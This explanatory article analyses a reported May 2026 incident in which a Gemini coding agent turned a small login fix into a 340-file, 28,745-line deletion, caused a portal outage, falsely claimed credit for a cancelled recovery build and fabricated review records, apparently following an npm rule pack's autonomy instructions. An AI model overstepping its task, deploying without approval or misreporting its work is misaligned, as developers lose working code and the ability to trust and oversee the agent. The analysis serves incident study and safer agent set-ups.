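# The Gemini coding agent that reportedly deleted nearly 30,000 lines of code and caused an outage (May 2026)

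## The tools involved: coding agents, rule files and automatic deployment

In May 2026 a software developer wrote on Reddit that a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 model had deleted 28,745 lines of working code when its task was a login fix of about 70 lines. According to the post, another change by the agent took the developer's live web portal offline for 33 minutes, and the agent then reported a recovery it had not carried out and added invented review records to the project. *Incident 1673* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, dates the events to 20 May and says Google had not independently verified them.

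### The agent loop

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and sometimes deploy software (put a version into live use). An ordinary program, usually called a harness, connects the model to these tools and runs in a loop.

Suppose a developer tells the agent that users with a plus sign in their email address cannot log in. The harness sends the model this message along with a list of the available tools. The model requests one of them, such as a search of the project for the word "login". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back. The model may then request the contents of a file, then a change to four lines of it, then a run of the project's tests, with each result added to the text before the next request. The loop ends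 when the model produces a message to the developer instead of another tool request.

Every action passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to stop one. It can display an approval prompt, which asks a person for permission, and do nothing until the person answers. Google's own agent product has such a setting, and the user guide *Google Antigravity* recommends a review policy under which the agent changes no file without the developer's explicit approval. However, a modest task can take dozens of steps, so the prompts interrupt the developer often, and someone who has already approved thirty of them may not read the next one closely.

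The closing message also calls for some caution, because the model writes it like everything else, as a continuation of the text so far. Nothing in the basic loop checks it against what the commands actually did.

### Antigravity 2.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google (2026) announced the Gemini 3.5 series and an upgraded version of its agent platform, Antigravity, on 19 May 2026, one day before the date in the incident database. Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026) describes Antigravity 2.0 as a desktop application in which a developer can run several agents in parallel, have them delegate parts of a job to subagents, and schedule background tasks. It also connects to Firebase, the Google platform for building and running apps that was involved in the reported outage. A command-line version has the same core abilities, and Google's *Accelerating Development with Antigravity CLI* lists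 editing several files within one task as one of them. This is useful because repairs often require changes to more than one file, but it also means that a single request can change many parts of a project.

These products ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash at launch. According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), Flash became generally available that day through Antigravity, the Gemini API and Android Studio, while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was in internal use and due the following month. Android Central's *Google thinks Gemini 3.5 Flash can finally make AI agents more useful* (2026) reported the same from the launch event. Flash was therefore the only 3.5 model that an outside developer could ordinarily have used on 20 May, so "Gemini 3.5" in the Reddit post most likely means Flash. We can't tell from the model's name which harness ran it, since other companies' tools can also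 call Gemini through the API.

Flash was a reasonable choice for this kind of work. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), recommends it for coding and for agents, and reports a score of 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Google's previous larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 70.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Flash and Pro were nearly level at 55.1% and 54.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.3%. These pass rates don't measure how much else a model changed while reaching a working answer.

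Flash accepts up to a million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the loop steadily fills that space with file contents and command output. On the card, Google DeepMind also reports results from a test of picking out the right passage among similar ones in a long text, with an average of 77.3% at 128,000 tokens and 26.6% at a million. An agent could plausibly lose track of an early instruction in a very long session in the same way, although nothing here shows that length played a part in the reported case.

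### Rule files and npm

Most coding agents accept rule files, which save developers from repeating the same instructions. A rule file is a text file in a project whose contents the harness gives to the agent as standing instructions. *Google Antigravity* explains that Antigravity's rules for one project sit in a folder inside it, while a file named GEMINI.md in the developer's home folder applies to every project. The guide's sample rules are routine, such as following the usual style for Python code and adding a description to every function.

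According to Agentpedia's *antigravity agents md guide*, a typed request lasts for one session, whereas the agent loads the project file AGENTS.md at the start of every session. If files conflict, no user file can override Google DeepMind's core directives, and GEMINI.md takes precedence over the other files a user can write.

A rule reaches the model as text alongside the developer's request, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it. Google Cloud's *build with antigravity* files rules under "guardrails" and calls them "the governance layer of the development environment", which overstates their power. An approval prompt in the harness is a stronger safeguard, because it blocks deployment even when the model ignores a rule such as "Ask before deploying". A rule file can also tell the agent to skip asking, and it loads in the same way.

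Much therefore depends on who writes the rules. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the Chrome browser, keeps a folder of shared rules. A notice in that folder, *Agent Rules*, limits them to rules that suit all developers in almost all scenarios, and the project's settings keep each developer's personal rules out of the common repository. Instead of writing rules, a developer can also install a rule pack, which is a collection of rule files from a third party.

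The pack in this case arrived through npm, according to the trade-press account it-daily's *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident*. npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and provides a public collection of reusable packages. A project lists the packages it needs in a file named package.json, and the command "npm install" downloads them, along with any packages they depend on. The sample project in Firebase's *Serve dynamic content and host microservices with Cloud Run* lists only one package, a web framework called Express, but still relies on a good deal of other people's code because Express depends on other packages.

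Most packages contain code for the program to use, but a package can include any kind of file, and an installation script or setup command can copy files into the project. If those files are agent rules, text written by a stranger becomes part of the agent's standing instructions, and the developer may never have read it.

### From an edit to a live site

In the login example, once the agent has changed the four lines, the change still exists only in a working copy of the project, so visitors to the site see nothing new. The agent or the developer then makes a commit, which records a set of changes in the code repository. A commit usually goes first onto a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main code unchanged.

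The next step is normally a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the main code. GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting repositories, shows the number of lines added and removed on each pull request's page. A reviewer expecting a 70-line fix would notice a removal of 28,745 lines without reading any code. The reviewer can then reject the request, which leaves the live site unchanged.

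After approval, software usually handles deployment. Firebase's App Hosting service, for example, leaves little for a person to do. Firebase's *Understand App Hosting and how it works* describes how a new commit on a "live branch" chosen by the developer triggers a build, which turns the source code into a container, a package holding the program and what it needs to run. The container goes to Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers on demand, as a new revision that at first receives no visitors. Once the revision is complete and passes a health check, App Hosting by default immediately directs all new requests to it.

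With the default settings, the last human decision is whether to let a commit onto the live branch. If the agent has permission to push to that branch, its commits can be deployed without any human decision. To limit this, developers can switch off automatic rollouts and start each one by hand, or name folders in which changes never trigger a rollout, as Firebase's *Manage rollouts and releases* describes. They can also set GitHub to reject commits to a branch that don't come through an approved pull request.

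When a bad version goes live, a rollback returns the service to an earlier working version. App Hosting keeps the containers from earlier builds, so it can direct traffic back to an old one without rebuilding the app. This takes seconds, according to Firebase's *App Hosting updates* (2025). The slower alternative is to rebuild the app from an old commit with current settings, which helps if, for example, a password or access key has changed since then. Both methods leave the faulty commit on the live branch until somebody reverses it, so the next automatic rollout from that branch can bring the fault back.

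### How a wrong service name can take a site down

The reported outage involved Firebase Hosting, a different service with a confusingly similar name, or at least the kind of setting that Firebase Hosting uses. Hosting serves fixed files such as images and ready-made pages, and it can forward other requests to a program on Cloud Run. A file named firebase.json holds the instructions for this, and the developer publishes them by running "firebase deploy" in the project folder. An agent with a command line and the right credentials can run this command too. The command uses the files in the folder, whether or not anyone has committed or reviewed them.

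The line that matters is the rewrite setting, which determines which service answers a web request. A minimal firebase.json for a portal might look like this, in the format that Firebase's *Configure Hosting behavior* prescribes:

```json
{
  "hosting": {
    "public": "public",
    "rewrites": [
      {
        "source": "**",
        "run": {
          "serviceId": "customer-portal",
          "region": "us-central1"
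        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The "public" entry names the folder of fixed files. The two asterisks after "source" are a pattern that matches every address on the site, and "run" forwards matching requests to Cloud Run. "serviceId" must be the name the developer gave the service when deploying it. According to Google Cloud's *Deploy container images to Cloud Run services*, a name must be unique only within one region of one project, so the right name with the wrong region can also fail to identify a service.

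If "customer-portal" were replaced with "customer-portal-web", an equally plausible name, the file would still be valid JSON text and would pass a syntax check. When a visitor requested the login page, Hosting would look first for a redirect and then for a fixed file at that exact address. Finding neither, it would apply the rewrite and forward the request to a service that doesn't exist, and the visitor would get a 404 ("not found") error. The account and search pages would fail in the same way because one pattern covers them all. Only addresses with a fixed file behind them, such as a logo, would still work, since Firebase places exact file matches ahead of rewrites.

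The portal program may be working normally throughout. It is still running on Cloud Run under its old name, but Hosting no longer sends anyone to it, so the damage is quick to undo once someone finds it. Firebase's *REST Resource* defines a version of a Hosting site as its static files together with its configuration, so restoring an earlier version also restores the earlier rewrite setting.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with part of Firebase's documentation. According to it-daily, the new target in the developer's configuration was "syntactically valid but non-existent". The Firebase page that confirms that requests to a deleted Cloud Run service produce a 404 also states that a configuration update fails if the service does not exist at that moment. By that rule, Hosting should have rejected an invented name when the agent tried to deploy it, and the old version should have stayed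 live.

The report of 404 errors could still be accurate. The name may have belonged to a real service that had no pages at those addresses. The configuration would then have passed the check, and visitors would have seen the same 404 errors. Alternatively, someone may have deleted the service after the deployment, or the developer's site may have used a different routing arrangement that lacks the check. The first explanation seems the simplest, but choosing between them would require the configuration file and the deployment log.

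## What the developer reported and how well it is established

The public account of the incident comes from one post on r/Bard, a Reddit forum that uses the old name of Google's Gemini chatbot. The developer wrote that one change deleted the code and a separate change caused the outage, so each claim needs its own evidence. Articles about the post often imply that the site went down because the code was deleted.

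### A small fix and a very large pull request

*Gemini Broke A Live Portal For 33 Minutes, Deleted 28,745 Code Lines* (Bondarev, 2026) gives the clearest description of the task. The developer asked Gemini 3.5 to close authentication gaps in eight functions across three files, which meant changing about 70 lines. The functions were server actions, which run on the server but can be called by a page in the visitor's browser, so each one has to check for itself who is calling. Suppose one of them changes a customer's delivery address. Hiding the "change address" button from people who haven't logged in doesn't protect the function, because anyone who can imitate the page's request can still call it. The usual repair is a short check at the top of the function that looks for a valid login and stops with an error if there isn't one.

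Seventy lines across eight functions is about nine lines each, a plausible size for such a check. A reviewer would expect eight similar insertions and almost no deletions.

The pull request that the agent reportedly opened was on another scale. It touched 340 files, added about 400 lines and deleted 28,745.

| | Requested fix | Pull request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 3 | 340 | about 113 to 1 |
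| Lines added or deleted | about 70 | about 29,145 | about 416 to 1 |

The agent deleted about 72 lines for every line it added. It is unclear from the retellings whether the 70-line fix was included. If it was, it made up about a quarter of one percent of the changed lines, and a reviewer would have had to find its three files among 337 others. If the figures are right, this is a plain case of overreach, meaning that the agent acted beyond the task it was given.

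By these figures, the change mostly removed code rather than editing it. GitHub counts an edited line as one deletion plus one addition, so the 400 additions can account for at most about 400 of the deletions. The other 28,300 lines were deleted without replacement. The additions average just over one line per file, so the agent probably deleted many files entirely.

The line count is a poor measure of loss. It covers every text file in the project, including style sheets, page templates and files that other tools generate, and a single generated file can run to thousands of lines. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, keeps earlier versions, so a deletion in a pull request doesn't destroy anything the repository already held. Bondarev and it-daily write that the agent opened the pull request but don't say that anybody merged it, and if nobody did, the 28,745 lines stayed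 in the main code.

According to it-daily, the portal's operators had to return the entire environment to an earlier stable version. That is one hint that more of the agent's work went live, but the faulty routing change alone could have required the rollback.

The pull request reportedly also contained a migration script unrelated to the task. Such a script usually changes the structure or contents of a database, and Git can't reverse those changes because the data sits outside the repository. Running the script could therefore have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Neither retelling says that the script ran or mentions any lost data.

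### The 33-minute outage

The English-language articles give the length of the outage but few details of what happened during it. The fullest accounts come from 36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet, and reach English readers in translation. The reported timeline below appears to count from the first errors.

| Minute | Reported event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The portal starts returning 404 errors |
| 19 | The agent makes a second commit |
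| 21 | The developer cancels the build of that commit |
| 22 | The developer begins a rollback |
| 33 | The portal is back in service |

Two-thirds of the outage had passed before the rollback began. The timeline is blank for the first 19 minutes. The developer may not have noticed the errors, or may have been looking for the cause or waiting for the agent to repair them. The developer then cancelled the build within two minutes of the commit and started the rollback a minute later, so by then they were clearly watching and had stopped relying on the agent.

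The rollback took 11 minutes, which is slow for switching back to a stored version. That time would be less surprising if the developer rebuilt the portal from an old commit or first had to work out which setting was wrong. The delay is no reason to doubt the account, but it suggests that the developer had no practised way of rolling back.

A bigger problem is that the reported cause conflicts with the order of events. Bondarev blames the outage on the second commit, in which the agent pointed the rewrite setting at a Cloud Run service that didn't exist, and it-daily likewise attributes it to "a second automated coding action". But in the timeline, that commit came 19 minutes after the outage began, too late to have started the errors. The developer also cancelled its build two minutes later, and a cancelled build normally deploys nothing.

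One of several possible explanations is that "second" refers to different commits. The agent may have made the huge deletion in its first commit, taken the portal down with a routing change in its second, and then made another commit at minute 19. A developer describing only the outage might well call the minute-19 commit the second, because it was the second to concern the routing.

It's also possible that the routing change was in the agent's first commit and that the second was an attempted repair. If so, the retellings attribute the fault to the wrong commit. Bondarev calls the cancelled build a "recovery build" and it-daily calls it a "recovery deployment". Both terms fit this reading, but they also fit the one in which there were three commits.

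A third possibility is that the agent deployed the change before committing it, which the "firebase deploy" command allows. The agent could have published the wrong setting at minute 0 and committed it only at minute 19. A developer who later searched the history for the faulty line would have found it in the second commit and naturally concluded that this commit caused the outage. This reading does not easily explain the word "recovery", unless the same commit also contained an attempted repair.

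The clock may instead have started before the errors, for example at the agent's first deployment. A commit at minute 19 could then have come before the outage, but the outage would have lasted at most 14 minutes, not the 33 reported in all the retellings.

Because the cancelled build was described as a recovery attempt, it is more likely than not that the commit at minute 19 was a repair and that an earlier change caused the errors. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, since Bondarev and it-daily were both retelling the same post. Their shared wording probably shows what the developer wrote, but the developer could have misremembered the order, as people often do when they write up an outage soon after it.

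### The recovery message

After the developer rolled the portal back, according to Bondarev, the agent produced a status message saying that production had been restored and traffic was going to the right place. The message referred to the recovery build, which the developer had cancelled. According to it-daily, the actual repair was a separate manual rollback containing none of the agent's changes.

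How false the message was depends on when it appeared. If it came after minute 33, it described the portal correctly, because the site was working and visitors were reaching the right service, but its explanation was false, because the agent's build had contributed nothing. Digital Trends, a consumer technology site, seems to have understood the post this way. Its opening line, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, refers to notes that "made it sound as if it had fixed the failure itself".

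If the message instead appeared while the rollback was still running, between minutes 22 and 33, it was also wrong about the state of the portal. That error would have been more dangerous during the outage, because a developer who believed the message might have abandoned the rollback. The retellings place the message "after the rollback", which most naturally means after it finished but could mean after it started.

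The two errors require different checks. Anyone can catch a false claim that a site is working by loading a page. But the page also loads when the explanation of why the site is working is false, so the developer has to look up the build by its number and see that its status is "cancelled". Someone who skipped this step would believe that the agent's last commit was live, and might build further work on it or let the next automatic deployment release it.

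The developer reportedly knew otherwise, having cancelled the build by hand. This contradiction is one of the easiest parts of the account to check, because hosting services list each build and its status. The agent also reportedly added consultation logs and a post-mortem to the repository. Those would be harder to check, because whether they are false depends on whether the reviews they describe took place.

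### Conflicts between the retellings

The Register, a British technology news site, opens its report with the claim that the agent deleted "nearly 30,000 lines of working production code", and both it-daily and Bondarev also write "working production code". The shared phrase suggests that the three outlets took it from each other or from the post, rather than judging the code independently.

Bondarev and it-daily also mention e-commerce templates among the deleted files. Many web projects start from a ready-made template, and one built for online shops could easily leave behind product pages and shopping-cart files that a customer portal never uses. Perhaps most of the 28,745 lines were leftovers of this sort. The pull request is compatible with that, since it removed hundreds of files and replaced them with almost nothing. The outage is also compatible with it, because removing tens of thousands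 of lines that a portal depends on would normally make the build fail or break particular functions, whereas the 404 errors, according to the retellings, came from a routing change.

But it-daily lists the templates in addition to the 28,745 lines of working code, while Bondarev's sentence could mean either that or that the total includes them. Both describe the templates as unrelated, presumably to the task, so the portal may still have used them. The argument from the outage also fails if nobody merged the pull request, because deleting even essential code does no damage on an unmerged branch.

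Whether the deleted code was in use affects how serious the deletion was. Deleting 28,745 lines of code in daily use could remove most of a small application, while deleting unused templates could even count as tidying up. It matters less to whether the agent overreached. A developer who asks for eight login checks hasn't asked for a clean-up, and a clean-up of this size hides the security fix that somebody needs to review.

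The retellings also differ on what the task was. According to it-daily, the agent ignored repeated instructions to preserve existing functions "during a large-scale codebase refactoring". Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. A pull request touching 340 files would be normal for a large refactoring, so the complaint would be only about the deletions. If the task was instead a fix in three files, nearly everything in the pull request went beyond it.

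The evidence favours the account that the agent was asked for a fix rather than a refactoring. Bondarev gives the number of functions, files and lines, which are consistent with each other, while it-daily gives no details of the supposed refactoring. The AI Incident Database also describes "a requested authentication fix". The 72 to 1 ratio of deletions to additions is further evidence against refactoring, which mostly moves and rewrites code and so tends to produce roughly similar numbers of each.

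A writer could easily have inferred a refactoring from the result. Confessions of AI Agent's *Day 52* (2026), a satirical blog post about the incident, guesses that the cause was "likely a botched refactor", and it-daily may have turned a similar guess into a description of the request. Both versions could also be partly right, since the login fix may have been one step in a longer reorganization, or the agent may have called its own pull request a refactoring. The developer's first messages in the session would show which explanation is correct.

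The accounts also differ on who was involved. Bondarev and the AI Incident Database describe one developer, who rolled the portal back by hand. In it-daily's version, "administrators" intervene, "human engineers" cancel the deployment, and a "post-incident analysis" traces the behaviour to the third-party package that supplied the rule pack. This wording suggests a company with an operations team and a formal investigation. Bondarev attributes the same finding to the developer, and nothing else in the coverage points to an independent analysis. So when it-daily reports that the model was not at fault, it is repeating the diagnosis of the developer whose portal went down, who had good access to the facts but also a stake in the answer.

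### One post and many articles

Coverage grew quickly. The Register published its report on 21 May, and Bondarev's article two days later described the Reddit post as viral. The articles mostly repeat one another, and some add errors, so their number does not make the event well attested.

Saha's *Gemini Outage Raises New Concerns Over AI in Production* suggests that the cause was either a wrongly executed command or a lack of safeguards. It doesn't mention the rule pack, which was the explanation the developer gave in the post. Saha also writes that the 28,745 lines were deleted "during the event", which treats the deletion and the outage as one event.

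*Day 52* goes further and has the agent write a five-page essay claiming that the 404 errors were really "optimised latency". The essay is a joke, and the blog is openly satirical. But the post cites The Register's article as its source and mixes the invented essay with details from the news, so a careless reader or an automated summary could repeat the essay as fact.

The story changed again when it reached Google's developer forum. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a user complains that Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, deleted a folder named after a competitor's product. As background, the user writes that Gemini CLI has "a documented history" of deleting "30,000+" lines of production code and producing fake recovery reports. This is almost certainly the r/Bard incident. The developer reported 28,745 deleted lines, which The Register rounded to "nearly 30,000" and it-daily's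 headline to 30,000. The forum user presents this one person's claim as documented and attributes the deletion to Gemini CLI, which neither Bondarev nor it-daily names.

The AI Incident Database's entry on the story, number 1673, is more carefully worded. It marks the parties and systems involved as "alleged", separates the sweeping changes from the routing change that caused the outage, and gives no figure for the deleted lines. The entry lists two reports, from The Register and Digital Trends. The database's editors don't investigate the underlying facts, so an entry shows only that the press reported an incident. Citing this one alongside The Register as a second confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

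The entry is also the only one of these accounts to mention Google's position. It says that Google "had not independently verified the incident", which is not a denial. That might reflect an answer Google gave to a reporter, or the editor might have been noting that no confirmation existed. Bondarev, Saha and it-daily don't quote the company.

Google could probably check more of the story than any other outsider, because the model, the hosting service and Cloud Run were all Google's, and each would normally leave records of requests or deployments. To find those records, Google would need to know which account was involved, and none of the retellings names the developer or the portal. It would also have to respect the customer's privacy in anything it published.

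Earlier complaints about Google's agents were better sourced. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* quotes a report by The Register on an Antigravity user who lost the entire contents of a drive. The reporters contacted the user, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who asked them to print only a first name and an initial, and Google said it was investigating. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI had destroyed files during what should have been a simple move. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* says that Gupta was a product lead at a cybersecurity firm and posted the complaint on GitHub under an account linked to his real name. Both cases still depended heavily on the user's own account, but each involved an identifiable person whom others could question.

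### The case for suspending judgment

The developer is the only witness, and Bondarev, Saha and it-daily cite no evidence outside the Reddit thread. None of them reports seeing the repository or the build logs. If the developer was mistaken or dishonest, every article that relied on the post is wrong in the same way.

The exact figures do little to change this. A number like 28,745 may have been copied from a screen, but it is as easy to invent as a round one. Other technical detail is also easy to invent now that a language model can write a convincing incident report in seconds. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a supposed whistleblower who had already fooled a large audience with a viral Reddit post accusing a food delivery company. When the reporter asked for proof of identity, the man sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge, which turned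 out to have been generated by Google Gemini. Asked for more, he supplied a document titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling".

By May 2026, stories of coding agents that destroyed files and then apologized at length were familiar, so someone inventing this one would also have had plenty of examples to draw on. Many developers would have found another such story easy to believe. According to it-daily, other engineers described similar experiences. Their accounts show that such failures are plausible, but they were talking about their own projects and couldn't confirm what had happened in this one.

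Two details of the account don't fit. The timeline puts the supposed cause of the outage 19 minutes after the outage began, and by Firebase's own rule, Hosting should have rejected the non-existent service. Each problem has an innocent explanation, but both explanations require changing a detail of the account, so its other details may also be unreliable.

The timeline is also tight. The Register published its report on 21 May, only two days after the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash. In that time the developer would have had to put the new model to work on a live portal, suffer the outage, restore service, trace the agent's behaviour to a package and write it all up. That is possible, because developers often try a new model on its first day and the outage lasted barely half an hour. The model was already attracting attention on 20 May, when the blog post *Google Developer Trust and the Cost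 of Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) used it in an argument about whether developers should trust Google.

The same blog post discusses a much better documented outage that happened at almost the same time. Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications, and Railway's platform was down from 22:20 UTC on 19 May until about 06:14 the next morning. Railway published an incident report under its own name with exact times, which let outsiders criticize Railway's design as well as Google's mistake. Neither the company's name nor the time of day is public for the portal outage.

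The developer reported that a third-party rule pack contained instructions for the agent to skip confirmation and deploy on its own. This makes the account somewhat more credible, because someone inventing a story to embarrass Google would have little reason to add a detail that takes much of the blame off the model. It also reflects badly on the developer, who had let the package into the project.

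Bondarev's post also says that some of the package's rules were in Vietnamese and that it contained Turkish trigger phrases that looked like remnants of an unrelated template. A public npm package, *antigravity ide*, matches part of this description. Its listing has instructions in Vietnamese, and it sets up a project with a folder of agent rules and a GEMINI.md file. Socket, a company that checks open-source packages for security risks, gives the package's last update as 16 February 2026, three months before the incident.

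This modestly raises the odds that the developer was describing a real project, because the detail is too peculiar to be an obvious invention. But nobody has shown that this was the same package, and the listing doesn't establish that its rules directed agents to deploy without asking. A hoaxer could also have found the package and built the story around it.

Some parts of the account are better established than others. There is no reasonable doubt that a developer posted these claims. An agent probably made a far larger change than the developer wanted, and a routing error probably took a portal offline, since both are ordinary kinds of failure. The figures and the order of events are less certain because they depend on how carefully one person copied and remembered them. The explanation of why the agent behaved as it did is the least certain, because it depends on the developer's diagnosis,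 which could be wrong even if the report of the outage is accurate.

### Records that would settle the facts

The developer, or the services involved, should still have records that would settle most of the open questions. The pull request would show which files the agent deleted and whether anyone merged the deletions into the main code. Comparing the deleted files with the rest of the project would show whether the portal used them. The commit history would show which commit changed the rewrite setting.

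The build log would show whether the developer cancelled a build at minute 21 and which commit had started it. If the portal used Firebase Hosting, the site's release history would show when the faulty setting went live and the outage began. The repository alone could give a misleading order of events, because the agent could have deployed the setting without a commit.

The session transcript would contain the developer's exact request, every command the agent ran and any approval prompts the developer accepted. It would show whether the task was a fix or a refactoring, whether the recovery message came before or after the portal was working again, and whether the agent ignored a warning in a project file named memory.md, as the developer reportedly complained.

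How much these records would prove depends on their form. After the Uber Eats badge, a screenshot of a pull request should not persuade anyone by itself. Even a complete copy of the repository could contain false dates, because Git lets users set a commit's date to anything. A transcript saved on the developer's machine is ordinary text that anyone can edit. Records on GitHub's or Google's servers are much harder to fake, so the best evidence would be a link to the original pull request or a reporter's access to the project's hosting console.

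The developer may have had good reasons for not publishing any of this. The pull request would expose the private code of a live portal and, if the fix was not yet in place, would point attackers to eight functions that lacked a login check. A transcript can contain passwords or customer data. These concerns don't rule out a private inspection by a journalist or Google. They apply less to a list of the 340 file names with the number of lines deleted from each, which would be strong evidence of whether the agent had removed a working application or an unused shop template.

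## Four explanations of what went wrong

Even people who accepted the developer's account as broadly true disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the model, while others blamed the rule pack, the developer's set-up or the product that let the agent act. The AI Incident Database entry names Google DeepMind, the makers of agent systems and the people who deploy them, without attributing the incident to any one cause. It lists third-party rule packs among the implicated systems, alongside Gemini 3.5.

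Each explanation implies that the day would have gone differently if one thing had changed, so the explanations can be compared by their predictions.

### The model

One explanation is that Gemini itself was at fault. The developer asked for changes to eight functions, reportedly told the agent more than once to preserve what already worked, and kept a warning in a project file named memory.md. The agent reportedly went against all of this, then credited the recovery to a cancelled build and invented reviews. On this view, the rule pack explains little, because its reported rules covered confirmation, deployment and the rule files themselves, and none told the agent to delete an application or lie about a repair.

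The developer reportedly went back to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The complaints in the post are enough to justify the switch, since an agent that turns a small fix into 340 changed files takes more time to check than it saves, and invented reviews make the checking harder. But the switch is weak evidence about the cause, because it changed several things at once. Claude Code has a different harness as well as a different model, and it may not load the same rules. According to Agentpedia, Claude Code and several other tools support AGENTS.md, while GEMINI.md is Antigravity's own format. If the pack had put its rules in GEMINI.md, Claude Code might not have loaded them.

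A cleaner test would change only the model. Antigravity users can come close to this because the product also offers Claude models. In *Antigravity GEMINI models are completely useless in the past 1-2 weeks*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini ignored rules that Claude Opus followed. According to a later post, this happened in new conversations as well as long ones. This is consistent with the model being at fault, but it is an impression from everyday work, not a controlled comparison.

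Other forum users describe similar failures without blaming a rule pack. *Critical Bug Report* complains that Antigravity deleted working code despite the instruction "no deleting code". *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad* describes later Gemini models fabricating work in August 2026, although a project file named no_simulations_strict.md prohibited it. Much of the detail comes from a post-mortem that the agent wrote about itself, which is unreliable because the agent is accused of fabricating work. People tend to visit support forums when something has failed, so these threads can't show how common the failures are.

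The warning in memory.md is weaker evidence than the instructions in the developer's own messages, which the harness would normally have sent to the model. Agentpedia doesn't list memory.md among the places where Antigravity looks for rules. If the developer was using Antigravity, the warning may have reached the model only if the agent opened that file or another file pointed to it.

If Gemini was the cause, another model with the same rules and permissions would have produced a small pull request of about 70 lines and described it truthfully, though it might still have deployed it without asking. One reason to doubt that Gemini was the cause is a similar incident with a different agent. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of another developer's files in September 2026. Claude Code did admit the damage, however, which matters if the main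 complaint about Gemini is its false reports.

### The rule pack

An article in the Chinese outlet 36Kr called the agent "too obedient". The agent had a short request for a fix and standing rules that pushed it to act alone. In this reading, it followed the rules because they were more forceful.

This explains the outage well. An agent told to deploy every successful build has no reason to ask whether a routing change should go live. The rules also reportedly required it to retry failed deployments without consulting anyone, and the commit at minute 19 looks like such a retry. The agent may even have invented the reviews to follow its instructions. According to it-daily, it said when questioned that it had written them to satisfy automated checks before deployment, although that explanation comes from the same agent that invented the reviews.

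The rules pack is harder to link to the deletions than to the deployment. Its deployment rules affect what happens to a change once it exists, and the pull request was already far too large by then. The pack could still have contributed to the deletions. The retellings only summarize its rules and may leave out relevant ones, or an agent given general orders to work independently may interpret its task more broadly.

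The developer may not have known what the package was. Bondarev writes that its design invited confusion with Google's Antigravity branding, so someone could have installed it thinking it came from Google. it-daily calls the package "compromised", which usually means that someone tampered with previously sound software, but neither article describes any tampering. The incident database's term, "autonomy rule pack", would also fit a product that did roughly what its buyers wanted by keeping an agent working without interruptions.

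This difference affects how much the developer is to blame. Many careful people could fall for a disguised package, but someone who deliberately installed a pack to stop the agent asking questions would have accepted much of the risk, even without expecting this result.

36Kr calls the agent too obedient, while it-daily says the model was not at fault at all. Even if the rules triggered the incident, that would not clear the model. If the developer told the agent to preserve existing functions and it gave more weight to a stranger's file, then obeying the wrong text was a fault in the model itself.

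One group accuses Gemini of ignoring instructions and the other of following them too readily, and both could be right about the same session. The agent reportedly ignored instructions to hold back and followed instructions to go ahead. A model trained to finish tasks might well give more weight to instructions to go ahead, though it would take an experiment to show that Gemini does.

On 36Kr's reading, without the pack the agent would have asked before deploying, and the developer could have caught the wrong service name. The claim by it-daily that the model was not at fault is much stronger. It is true only if, without the pack, the agent would also have kept to the eight functions and invented nothing.

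### The developer's set-up

Bondarev writes that one commenter on the Reddit thread asked why anyone runs autonomous agents on live systems at all. The security commentator Paul Asadoorian made a similar point, emphasizing how the developer had arranged the work.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing what went wrong inside the agent. Models make mistakes, packages behave unexpectedly, and people mistype service names too. A developer can't prevent every mistake but can limit the damage. In this case, the agent was able to change what the portal's visitors saw before anyone had effectively reviewed the change.

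The word "effectively" matters because a set-up can include a review step that does nothing. it-daily reports that in many of the similar cases other engineers described, the developers had approved several permission prompts without fully reading them.

A Google Cloud article makes the same case from the operator's side. Its author warns that without a human in the loop or a policy engine, an agent "optimizes for its goal using whatever it can find". A policy engine is a program, separate from the model, that decides whether a requested action may run. The author added one that verifies permission before every tool call, replaced names and email addresses in templates with placeholders, and removed some old agents. These changes to the set-up would help with any vendor's model.

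The developer's share of the blame depends on what they knew. If the pack's rules were hidden, as Bondarev writes, the developer may have expected the agent to ask before it deployed anything. But a rule file can't give an agent the credentials to deploy, so the agent must have had that access already, perhaps because it ran under the developer's own login, as agents on a personal machine often do. Many developers never deliberately decide whether to give an agent that access.

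Reddit users responded in much the same way to the Claude Code deletion in September. Their discussion drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes a bot's summary of it. According to the summary, the community concluded that the user had neglected basic development practice. This explanation can also be convenient for vendors, and Amazon has used the phrase "user error" to defend its own coding agent.

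With a protected deployment, the agent would still have opened its huge pull request and might still have invented the reviews. But the portal would have stayed up instead of going down for 33 minutes, and the developer would have lost only some time. This prediction is the easiest of the four to believe because it doesn't require the model to behave any better. But the explanation behind it also leaves the most unexplained, since a lack of deployment protection doesn't account for why a three-file fix grew to 340 files.

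### The vendor's product

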